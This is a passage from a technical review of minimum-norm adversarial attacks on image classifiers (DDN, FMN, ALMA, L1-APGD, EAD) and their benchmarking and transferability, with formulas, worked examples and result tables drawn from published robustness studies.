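DDN's advantage is much clearer when both attacks use the same amount of computation. With a fixed c and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack produced an average L2 distortion of 0.99 on ImageNet, more than two and a half times DDN's, even though the experimenters had tuned c and the step size for each dataset.

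DDN also found smaller perturbations on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on L∞ attacks. Its mean distortion was 1.84, against 2.08 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the pictures. The mean fell to 1.69 when the smallest perturbation found by DDN, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool was used for each picture, so neither DDN nor Carlini–Wagner was consistently close to the minimum.

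An entry based on DDN placed first among untargeted attacks in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers had no direct access to the victim model. This is only weak evidence that DDN's examples transfer well, because the DDN paper suggests that the result may have come from using adversarially trained source classifiers.

### FMN: a moving limit for L1

DDN works only for L2. It always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which makes sparse perturbations harder to find. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, an attack that uses a projection instead of rescaling. If the perturbation is outside the radius, FMN moves it to the nearest point within the radius. Otherwise, FMN leaves it unchanged.

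For L1, this projection is soft-thresholding, the same operation as in EAD. EAD subtracts a fixed β from every change, while FMN calculates the threshold at each step so that the changes total ε. FMN therefore needs neither β nor c. For example, if the changes to three pixels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 and ε is 0.6, the threshold is 0.1 and the new changes are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

Let L be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that L is negative when the classifier is wrong. Each step of the L1 attack first updates the radius:

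- If no picture has succeeded yet, ε ← ‖δ‖₁ + L/‖∇L‖∞.
- If the current picture succeeds, ε ← ε(1 − γ), or the smallest successful distortion so far if that is lower.
- If the current picture fails after an earlier success, ε ← ε(1 + γ).

It then updates the perturbation with δ ← Π(δ − α∇L/‖∇L‖₂), where Π projects onto the new radius, and clips the pixels to their valid range. Both γ and α shrink during the run.

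The formula for the first case treats the classifier as linear. For the two-pixel classifier it gives 2/4 = 0.5, the exact minimum. The table shows the next few steps with α = 1 and γ = 0.05.

| Step | Radius | Change after projection | Fall in score (2 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | (−0.15, −0.35) | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.538 | (−0.07, −0.47) | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.511 | (0, −0.51) | 2.04 |

By the third step, the attack has dropped the less influential pixel altogether, and the L1 distortion is within about 2% of the minimum.

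Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries per run, counting each forward pass through the network as one query. They ran every attack with several settings or starting points and kept the best result for each picture, so the total was well above 1,000 queries. The table gives median L2 distortions for untargeted attacks on three of their networks.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
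|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Part of the large gap on the defended MNIST network comes from the short runs. In the DDN experiments, the Carlini–Wagner attack had up to 90,000 steps and reached a median of 2.11 on such a network, half its result here but still well above FMN's 1.23. On another defended MNIST network, DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN, with a median of 0.79 versus 0.94.

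The newer attacks save time by making fewer queries, since each query takes about as long. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, a query took about 26 milliseconds for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 24 for DDN and 25 for FMN. But the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 67 queries to get within 10% of its final distortion, compared with 13 for DDN and 28 for FMN.

For L1, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with two attacks that follow the decision boundary, BB and FAB, but not with EAD. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the median L1 distortion was 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for BB and 4.79 for FAB.

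### SLIDE, L1-APGD and the pixel range

FMN projects onto the L1 limit and then clips the pixels, which can leave part of the allowed distortion unused. In the three-pixel example, suppose the first pixel starts at 0.7, so it can rise by only 0.3. Clipping then turns changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 into 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which total 0.5, below the limit of 0.6.

The remedy is to project onto the L1 limit and the pixel range together. Shirian and colleagues give the solution for each pixel:

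zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), −xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the proposed change, xᵢ the original value and λ the threshold. If clipping alone leaves the total change above the limit, the attack repeatedly halves an interval to find the λ that brings the total down to the limit. In the example, λ is 0.025, and the changes are 0.3, 0.275 and 0.025, which add up to the full limit of 0.6.

L1-APGD (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses this joint projection. It is the L1 version of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. At each step, it changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients, moving each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) also changes only the values with the largest gradients, but it uses a different projection. Both attacks search within a fixed L1 budget, so finding a small perturbation requires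 repeated runs with different budgets.

Shirian and colleagues' uncapped runs allow a comparison at equal L1 budgets. On four CIFAR networks, L1-APGD fooled the classifier on 96–97% of the images, FMN on 92–96% and SLIDE on 89–93%. On ResNet-50, FMN and L1-APGD both succeeded on 89–90%, and SLIDE on 86.3%. On ViT-B/16, however, L1-APGD was the weakest at 63.5%, compared with 76.0% for FMN and 71.1% for SLIDE. Testing with L1-APGD alone would have made that network look considerably more robust than it was.

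### ALMA and the primal-dual attacks

ALMA keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight at every step. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it from a general method for constrained optimisation. The attack minimises

D(x + δ, x) + P(d, ρ, μ),

where D is the distortion and P is a penalty that depends on d, a measure of how far the picture is from misclassification. The multiplier μ is the slope of the penalty at the decision boundary and does much the same job as c. The parameter ρ controls how quickly the penalty gets steeper on the wrong side.

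ALMA calculates d by subtracting the highest other logit from the correct class's logit, then dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and so do logits of 500, 300 and 100. A defence therefore can't change d just by scaling up all the logits, as defensive distillation does.

After each step, ALMA measures the slope of the penalty at the current picture. This slope is above μ if the classifier is still right and below μ if it is wrong. Setting μ to the new slope causes sudden jumps, so the attack moves μ only part of the way, for example with μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1 × slope. If μ is 1 and the new slope is 3, μ becomes 1.2. On one MNIST picture, this smoothing reduced the final L2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. If no picture has fooled the classifier and d has hardly improved over a set number of steps, the attack raises ρ.

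A standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly solves the problem for one μ before updating μ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, so ALMA updates μ and the perturbation together. Unlike DDN, ALMA can minimise various distances, including L1, L2 and perceptual distances such as LPIPS.

PDGD and PDPGD, which Matyasko and Chau introduced in 2021, also search for the perturbation and the weight at the same time. These primal-dual methods use descent steps to change the perturbation so that the weighted sum falls, and ascent steps to raise the weight as long as the classifier is still right. PDGD uses ordinary gradients, while PDPGD handles the norm with a proximal step, which for L1 is again soft-thresholding.

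### AttackBench: equal query budgets

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. It counts forward and backward passes separately, so this allows about 1,000 ordinary steps. Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack's runs to fit the budget but kept its search over c. All of the attacks are untargeted.

The benchmark scores each attack by comparing its distortions with the smallest that any tested attack found for the same pictures. It first plots the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right against the distortion allowed. A stronger attack has less area under this curve. The score, called optimality, is

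(A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A*),

where A is the attack's area, A* is the area for the best known perturbations, and A₀ is the area if no attack succeeded in the range. The range ends where the best known perturbations have fooled the classifier on every picture. Suppose there are two pictures with best known distortions of 1 and 3, and an attack finds 1.5 and 3. The areas are A₀ = 3, A* = 2 and A = 2.25, so the score is 75%.

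The table gives the scores on five CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, using the library version of each attack with the highest average.

| Attack | No defence | Certified training | Training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | | | | | | |
| PDPGD | 96 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 97 | 93 |
| L1-APGD | 96 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 97 | 91 |
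| FMN | 97 | 75 | 94 | 91 | 95 | 90 |
| EAD | 82 | 61 | 48 | 83 | 86 | 72 |
| ALMA | 97 | 55 | 87 | 17 | 96 | 70 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| DDN | 98 | 89 | 98 | 83 | 97 | 93 |
| PDGD | 98 | 82 | 98 | 84 | 97 | 92 |
| FMN | 98 | 85 | 94 | 81 | 96 | 91 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96 | 58 | 81 | 79 | 94 | 82 |
| ALMA | 99 | 83 | 63 | 38 | 98 | 76 |

For L2, the Carlini–Wagner attack performs close to the best attack on the undefended network, even though its runs were shortened. Its average across networks is lower mainly because it does worse on two defended networks, especially the one with certified training, which aims to guarantee that no small perturbation changes the label.

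EAD does much worse than PDPGD, L1-APGD and FMN on every network. The selection rule can't explain the gap, because AttackBench checks every picture an attack tries and keeps the successful one with the lowest distortion, which for EAD amounts to the L1 rule. Early stopping may explain some of it, since EAD used only about 440 to 730 of the 2,000 queries with its default settings. On the network with adversarial training and extra data, EAD took about a third as long as PDPGD, while L1-APGD took three times as long as PDPGD. Cinà and colleagues didn't test whether EAD would catch up if it used all 2,000 queries.

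On four ImageNet networks, the gap was smaller. EAD averaged 90.7%, compared with 98.0% for L1-APGD and 97.3% for PDPGD, and took less than a quarter of PDPGD's time. EAD is therefore still a reasonable choice for a quick test on large images, though it would somewhat overestimate the network's robustness.

ALMA's averages are low because it did badly on a few networks. Its L2 attack was among the best on the undefended network and on the network trained adversarially with extra data, but it scored only 38% on the network with obfuscated gradients, which are hard for an attacker to follow.

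The choice of software can matter as much as the algorithm. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 82% in the AdvLib library and 65% in Torchattacks. L1-APGD fell from about 91% in its original code to 26% in the ART library. The ART version starts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it can try smaller budgets.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size. This fits the reasoning behind DDN and FMN, but the benchmark didn't vary these features one at a time. Fixed steps do have one advantage for L∞ attacks, which can be stopped early if they return to an earlier point. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut computation by up to 96%.

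### Combining attacks against 30 defended networks

Since no single attack is best on every network, running several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each picture should give a better estimate. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, worked out how to divide a query budget among attacks. They used 30 defended networks (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), with 1,000 pictures for each. They chose the combinations of attacks on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13.

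The L1 pool contained PDPGD, FMN, ALMA and APGDmin, a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius during the run, much as FMN does. The L2 pool also included DDN and PDGD. Neither pool included the Carlini–Wagner attack or EAD. Each run used at most 1,000 queries. Besides the standard run, an attack could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most could also start from five random points.

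An algorithm built each combination by repeatedly giving more queries to the run that would raise average optimality the most per extra query. The optimality score is the same as in AttackBench, except that the best known perturbations come from this pool. The table shows how the algorithm divided the smallest and largest budgets. APGDmin appears twice because it can use either cross-entropy or a ratio of logit differences as its loss.

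| Attack | L1, 4,000 queries | L1, 12,000 queries | L2, 4,000 queries | L2, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 1,900 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,100 |
| APGDmin, logit ratio | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| PDPGD | 800 | 2,700 | 0 | 0 |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| PDGD | not in pool | not in pool | 1,400 | 6,100 |
| ALMA | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| DDN | not in pool | not in pool | 0 | 0 |

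DDN had the highest L2 average among the attacks in the AttackBench table above, yet it received no queries here, while ALMA received 3,000. These results are compatible because attacks are chosen here for finding perturbations that the others miss. DDN could be strong on its own and still add little to PDGD and APGDmin. The two studies also used different networks.

Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test from 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks: APGD with two losses, FAB, and Square, a random search that doesn't use gradients. Each run measures only how many pictures the network still classifies correctly at one fixed distortion budget. To get a full curve, they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets for each network and joined the points with straight lines.

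With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks for L1 and on 12 of 13 for L2. On the remaining L2 network, it reached 99.95% against AutoAttack's 99.99%. The L1 combination averaged 98.9% optimality against AutoAttack's 97.8%, and the L2 combination averaged 99.6% against 97.1%. With only 4,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 networks for L1 and on 12 for L2.

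The scoring somewhat favours the combinations because their runs come from the pool that defines the best known perturbations, and AutoAttack's runs aren't in that pool. Joining points with straight lines also overestimates the area wherever the true curve bends inward, which makes AutoAttack look weaker.

A comparison at AutoAttack's usual budgets avoids both problems. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks for L1 and on all 13 for L2. On average, it lowered accuracy by a further 0.6 percentage points for L1 and 1.5 for L2. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under L2 attack was 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. The advantage seems solid for L2 but is small for L1.

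AutoAttack needed fewer queries than the combinations at a single perturbation budget, because it stops on a picture once one of its attacks succeeds. It used at most 3,682 queries per picture for L1 and 7,006 for L2 on the test networks, while the combinations always used their full 12,000. However, the combinations give the whole curve from one evaluation, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for every new budget.

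## Does raising the confidence of an example make it transfer?

Raising the confidence margin κ usually makes an example much more likely to fool a second classifier, but it also makes the perturbation larger. Chen and colleagues built targeted Carlini–Wagner examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a network trained with defensive distillation. The second network assigned the target class to 1.1% of the examples at κ = 0 and 87.4% at κ = 40.

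EAD did even better, peaking at 98.6%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that examples with low L1 distortion transfer better. The peak figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because EAD also uses a different optimiser.

### Why examples on the boundary rarely transfer

With κ = 0, a minimum-norm attack stops just past the source classifier's decision boundary. A victim classifier trained on similar data has a similar but not identical boundary, so it may well classify the example correctly.

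The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier shows how this happens. Its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, the picture's score is 2, and the label changes at 0. The smallest L2 change that changes the label is (−0.24, −0.32). Suppose the victim also gives the picture a score of 2 but weights the pixels as 4x₁ + 3x₂. It is as easy to fool as the source, since a change of length 0.4 is enough for either. But the change built on the source lowers the victim's score by only 4 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.32 = 1.92, so the victim still classifies the picture correctly.

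If the attacker requires a lead of κ = 0.1 on the source, the source's score has to fall by 2.1. The change grows by 5% to (−0.252, −0.336) and lowers the victim's score by 2.016, which is enough to fool the victim. A victim that differs more from the source needs a larger κ. If the victim's score were 5x₁ plus a constant, the original change would have to grow by 67%.

We should expect fewer than half of the κ = 0 examples to transfer, because the attack searches for the direction in which the source's boundary is closest, and another network's boundary is usually farther away in that direction. For two linear classifiers that are equally easy to fool, the victim's boundary is never nearer than the source's in that direction.

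Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, give much the same reason for the low transfer they measured on CIFAR-10. Between ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 3.9% of Carlini–Wagner examples made with κ = 0 transferred. DeepFool also stops just past the boundary, and 5.5% of its examples transferred.

### The first tests on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner expected that the more strongly one network misclassifies an example, the more likely another is to misclassify it too. To test this, they trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20 and then levelled off at nearly 100%.

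They then repeated the test with a second network trained by defensive distillation. Transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. They don't explain why the distilled network needed a higher margin. Its decision boundary may have been farther from the inputs, since their attack also needed 25% more L2 distortion when run directly on a distilled network.

Carlini and Wagner recommend this test to anyone who proposes a defence. If examples built on an undefended network still work on the defended one, an attacker can ignore the defence while building them. The test also works on defences that hide the defended network's gradients, because the attacker never needs them.

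### A lower rate in a later test

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) found much less transfer at the same margin. The researchers trained pools of up to 50 MNIST networks that shared one design but started from different random points. They built targeted Carlini–Wagner examples on one randomly chosen network and classified them with another chosen at random. The table gives the results for the pool of 50.

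| κ | Accuracy on the examples | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 92.5% | 1.91 |
| 10 | 82.5% | 2.21 |
| 20 | 59.6% | 2.84 |

About 40% of the examples fooled the second network at κ = 20, compared with nearly 100% for Carlini and Wagner. Even 40% overstates transfer, because it counts any wrong label as a success and because the second network drawn was the source network itself about once in 50 draws. The gap is surprising, since networks trained on the same data should, if anything, be more alike than networks trained on different halves. Over ten repeats, the result at κ = 20 varied by about 8.5 percentage points either way.

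Zhou and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, but their MNIST results are hard to interpret. Accuracy was still about 96% at κ = 20, and the mean L2 distortion had also barely changed, rising from 1.19 to 1.24. A larger margin should require a larger distortion, so the attack may not have been enforcing the margin.

### The same κ can mean different things

One possible reason for such disagreements is that κ is a difference between logits, and networks have logits of different sizes. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every lead without changing any predicted label. An example that had a lead of 10 would then satisfy κ = 20 without any change to the image.

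Ravikumar and colleagues' results show how much this could matter. They trained ten networks of each design, some with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and some with Adam, and measured untargeted transfer between networks of the same kind. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two designs, with the last column for projected gradient descent (PGD) with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Networks | Transfer, κ = 0 | Transfer, κ = 30 | L2 distortion, κ = 0 | L2 distortion, κ = 30 | Transfer, PGD |
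|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.9% | 82.9% | 0.18 | 0.99 | 89.9% |
| ResNet18, Adam | 3.1% | 25.1% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 98.2% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 3.4% | 86.8% | 0.24 | 1.04 | 83.0% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 49.1% |

Raising κ to 30 helped far less on the networks trained with Adam. For ResNet18, this is probably because the examples were still close to the boundary: κ = 30 required an L2 distortion of only 0.27 on these networks, compared with 0.99 on those trained with SGD. The distortion would be smaller if training with Adam produced larger logits, though Ravikumar and colleagues don't report their size. Very different boundaries can't be the reason, since 98% of the PGD examples transferred between the Adam-trained ResNet18 networks. For VGG11, closeness to the boundary can explain only part of the result, because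 PGD examples also transferred less well between the networks trained with Adam.

Transfer between the two kinds of ResNet18 also depended mostly on how the source network was trained. At κ = 30, 88.3% of examples built on SGD networks fooled Adam networks, but only 14.9% of those built on Adam networks fooled SGD networks.

A transfer rate measured with one source network at κ = 20 or κ = 40 is therefore weak evidence about the rate with another. Comparing two attacks at the same κ is more reasonable when both use the same source network, as in Chen and colleagues' test of EAD.

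### EAD against a distilled network

Chen and colleagues used an undefended MNIST network as the source and a network distilled at temperature 100 as the victim. They raised κ from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. The table gives targeted transfer for random targets and the average L2 distortion of the examples that transferred. The EAD results use the EN rule.

| κ | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner | Transfer, EAD | L2 distortion, Carlini–Wagner | L2 distortion, EAD |
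|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 8.4% | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 4.15 | 3.91 |
| 35 | 84.2% | 87.9% | 4.58 | 4.32 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 4.98 | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 6.40 | 6.42 |

EAD examples transfer clearly better than Carlini–Wagner examples only from κ = 35. EAD is slightly ahead at κ = 10, when few examples of either kind transfer, but the Carlini–Wagner attack does better from κ = 15 to κ = 30. This suggests that low L1 distortion does not always help examples transfer.

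Chen and colleagues also tested the iterated fast gradient method, and fewer than 2% of its examples transferred for random targets. For each picture they used the smallest budget that fooled the source, so these examples were also close to the boundary. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the method is bad at transfer, since a larger budget would have had much the same effect as a larger κ.

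### Comparing the attacks at similar distortion

EAD looks better against the Carlini–Wagner attack at similar L2 distortion than at equal κ. The Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 25 has an average L2 distortion of 3.84 and a transfer rate of 62.9%. EAD at κ = 30 has nearly the same distortion, 3.91, and a transfer rate of 76.3%. At a distortion of around 4.9, the rates are 87.4% for Carlini–Wagner and 95.2% for EAD.

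These averages cover only the examples that transferred. Pictures that need small changes tend to transfer first, so an attack that transfers less often can appear to have lower distortion. At κ = 0, the few Carlini–Wagner examples that transferred had an average L2 distortion of 1.03, compared with 1.97 for all the examples that worked on an undefended source. This could partly explain EAD's lower distortion at κ = 20, since fewer of its examples transferred.

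The bias nearly disappears for the easiest targets, where almost all examples transfer once κ reaches 25. At κ = 35, examples from both attacks always transfer, with an average L2 distortion of 3.01. EAD's lower L1 distortion (27.4 against 33.3) makes no difference to the transfer rate for these targets.

For random targets at κ = 35 and 40, the bias should work against EAD, because more of its examples transferred and its average distortion therefore includes more of the difficult ones. EAD's average is still lower, so its lead at high margins seems real for this pair of networks. Its apparent advantage at lower margins is doubtful.

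The changes are also quite large by this point. At κ = 40, both attacks have an average L2 distortion of nearly 5, while the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's MNIST example were only 2.83 apart. With EAD at κ = 50, the largest change to a pixel averages 0.98, almost the whole range from black to white. Zhou and colleagues found that image quality dropped significantly as κ rose. Chen and colleagues didn't ask people whether they could still read the original digits, so some images counted as successes may no longer have a clear correct label.

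### Why transfer falls again at very high κ

Both attacks eventually transfer less well as κ rises. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may fail to find an example with a large enough margin. Their results for the easiest targets support this, because transfer stays at 100% from κ = 35 to κ = 60 for both attacks. A larger margin therefore doesn't seem to hurt transfer when the attack can reach it.

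The fall comes from the harder targets. The next table gives the results for the hardest target for each picture.

| κ | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner | Transfer, EAD | L2 distortion, Carlini–Wagner | L2 distortion, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| 30 | 23.0% | 23.7% | 6.92 | 5.40 |
| 35 | 30.5% | 47.4% | 8.07 | 6.18 |
| 40 | 21.0% | 71.3% | 9.09 | 6.98 |
| 45 | 7.4% | 86.2% | 10.21 | 7.90 |
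| 50 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 10.80 | 8.85 |
| 60 | 0% | 13.3% | none | 10.30 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack peaks at 30.5% and EAD at 87.0%. Most of EAD's advantage comes from this, as Chen and colleagues also point out.

The way the software counts successes probably makes the fall steeper. At κ = 50, Carlini's code rejects a picture that reaches a lead of 45, even though it might well have fooled the victim. Chen and colleagues built on the same framework and must have used a similar rule, because otherwise, whatever the value of κ, their attack would return the least distorted success, which lies right at the boundary. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by retrying the failed pictures with a lower κ.

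Chen and colleagues don't report how often each attack reached its margin on the source network, so we can't tell how many examples failed to transfer and how many the attack failed to produce.

### Penalty or solver?

EAD's lead could come from its L1 penalty or from its solver, which replaces Adam and tanh. Setting β to 0 would remove the penalty and keep the solver. Chen and colleagues did this when attacking a network directly but not when testing transfer, so their transfer results can't separate the two explanations.

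Their explanation is that shrinking and thresholding make EAD a "robust version" of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They don't test this, and there is no general reason for a sparser change to transfer better. In the two-pixel example, the change with the least L1 distortion is (0, −0.5). It lowers the score of the victim with weights 4 and 3 by only 1.5, so it has to grow by 33% to fool that victim. The L2 change has to grow by only 4%. If the victim relied entirely on the second pixel, the L1 change would do better. Which change transfers better therefore depends on whether the two classifiers rely on the same pixels.

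Several results suggest that the solver matters. The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises only L2 distortion, so with a perfect optimiser it should never need more L2 distortion than EAD for the same picture, target and κ. Yet its average L2 distortion is 6.92, compared with 5.40 for EAD, on the hardest targets at κ = 30, where the two attacks transfer about equally often. The transferred examples may come from different pictures, but the gap is large enough that Adam, the attack's optimiser, likely missed better solutions.

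A smaller difference remains even without the penalty. When Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST network with β = 0 and κ = 0, EAD's solver needed an average L2 distortion of 2.51 for the hardest targets, versus 2.64 for Adam with tanh. The gap could easily widen when a large κ makes the problem harder.

The L1 and EN rules are two ways of selecting an example from the same search. At κ = 50, switching from the EN rule to the L1 rule lowered average L1 distortion from 66.2 to 62.0 and transfer from 98.6% to 98.1%. Over the whole range of κ, the transfer rates under the two rules never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Slightly lower L1 distortion therefore made little difference to transfer here, though this doesn't rule out an effect of the penalty on the search itself.

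Sharma and Chen (2017) varied β directly in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, but they attacked an adversarially trained network instead of a distilled one. β had relatively little effect at the κ with the highest transfer rate, which fits the view that the solver explains EAD's higher peak on the distilled network. A larger β helped considerably at lower κ. This is evidence that the L1 penalty helps transfer, but EAD had no clear lead at those values of κ in the distillation test. Sharma and Chen's best β was 0.01, ten times the value that Chen and colleagues normally used, so a larger β might also have helped against the distilled network at low κ.

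### Too few steps?

The Carlini–Wagner attack may also have needed more steps. At κ = 40, Carlini and Wagner reported 100% transfer to a distilled network, while Chen and colleagues measured 87.4% with the same attack, running it for 9,000 steps per picture. Carlini and Wagner don't say how many steps they used in their transfer test, but they used 200,000 when they compared loss functions.

Short runs could be a particular problem with tanh on MNIST. In Carlini's code, a black pixel starts at a w of about −7 and becomes mid-grey only when w reaches 0. With a step size of 0.01, Adam can need several hundred steps to get there, which leaves limited time to improve a picture in which many black pixels have to become nearly white. EAD changes pixel values directly, so it doesn't have this delay.

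The two tests also used different networks, so κ = 40 may have been a stricter requirement in one than in the other. Carlini and Wagner plotted targeted and untargeted transfer separately but didn't say which reached 100%. If they meant untargeted transfer, which is easier, the results might not conflict.

### A pure L2 attack with another solver

Further evidence about the solver comes from *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Its L2 attack has no L1 penalty. It uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the problem between two copies of the picture. One copy, x, stays close to the original x₀, and the other, z, has to fool the classifier. A third set of numbers, s, keeps track of how far apart the copies are. Each round has three steps:

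1. Set x to a weighted average of the original and z − s: x = (2x₀ + ρ(z − s))/(2 + ρ).
2. Use Adam and the tanh substitution to find a new z that lowers the misclassification loss without moving far from x + s.
3. Add the remaining difference, x − z, to s.

The constant ρ, which is 20 in the experiments, controls how strongly differences between the copies are penalized. Suppose a pixel is originally 0.40, z is 0.51 and s is 0. The first step gives x = (2 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.51)/22 = 0.50. If z stays at 0.51, s becomes −0.01 and the next x is about 0.509, so the copies move closer together.

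The ADMM attack has an average L2 distortion of 1.87 when run directly on an undefended MNIST network with random targets, compared with 2.00 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its L1 distortion is slightly higher (22.5 against 22.3).

The Carlini–Wagner attack's L2 distortion could therefore be reduced, even without an L1 penalty. These figures are for κ = 0, though, and don't measure transfer.

The ADMM attack still uses Adam and tanh, but it ran for 90,000 steps (ten rounds, with nine values of c per round and 1,000 steps per value), ten times as many as Chen and colleagues used for EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The extra steps alone might explain its lower distortion. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for 90,000 steps in Chen and colleagues' transfer test would show whether it can transfer as well as EAD, and running EAD with β = 0 would show how much the L1 penalty contributes.

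## Do examples with an L1 penalty transfer to adversarially trained networks?

On MNIST, examples made with an L1 penalty do transfer to an adversarially trained network, provided the attacker may change pixels by more than the network was trained to resist. Defensive distillation is a weak test of transfer because it mostly hides gradients. Sharma and Chen tried EAD on a much stronger defence, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which put their best examples in the wrong class the attacker had chosen 98.5% of the time. But Mądry and colleagues had trained the network only against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and these examples turned some pixels from black to white.

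### The network and the public challenge

Mądry and colleagues treat adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every δ in S.

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss on the correct label y, and S is the set of perturbations the network should withstand. On MNIST, S contains every perturbation with an L∞ distortion of at most 0.3. They can't solve the inner maximization exactly, so they approximate it with 40 steps of PGD from a random starting point, then update the weights on the altered pictures.

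The network is small, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. With ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of test pictures correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. With adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on unaltered pictures, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. Accuracy was still 93.9% under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss and κ = 50, so a high confidence margin is little help if the attack has to stay within 0.3.

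Madry Lab's *mnist challenge* (2017) invited outsiders to find stronger attacks on its adversarially trained network. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test pictures, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The lab kept the weights secret until October 2017, so the early entries were transfer attacks, and the best one reduced accuracy only to 92.76%. After the lab released the weights, white-box attacks lowered accuracy further, to 89.62% using PGD with 50 random restarts and to 88.00% by August 2021. The network therefore held up well for years against changes within the 0.3 limit.

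### How well the examples transferred

Sharma and Chen dropped the limit. They built examples from 1,000 random test pictures, using either one undefended network or an ensemble of three as the source, all with the same architecture as the victim. They ran EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack for as many steps as in the distillation test.

They compared these attacks with PGD and with I-FGM, which here means PGD without a random start. For both, they tried L∞ limits from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest transfer rate. The table shows the results for the ensemble, with β = 0.01 for EAD. The L1, L2 and L∞ distortions are averages over the successful examples.

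| Attack | Targeted transfer | Distortion | Untargeted transfer | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 / 8.95 / 0.60 | 99.9% | 270.5 / 13.27 / 0.80 |
| I-FGM | 75.1% | 144.5 / 7.41 / 0.92 | 99.8% | 199.4 / 10.66 / 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 / 2.48 / 0.55 | 4.9% | 23.2 / 1.70 / 0.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 68.1 / 4.86 / 0.87 | 71.3% | 51.0 / 3.70 / 0.76 |
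| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 / 8.04 / 0.99 | 99.1% | 78.7 / 5.60 / 0.94 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 70 | 34.8% | 169.7 / 10.88 / 0.99 | 99.0% | 119.4 / 8.10 / 0.99 |
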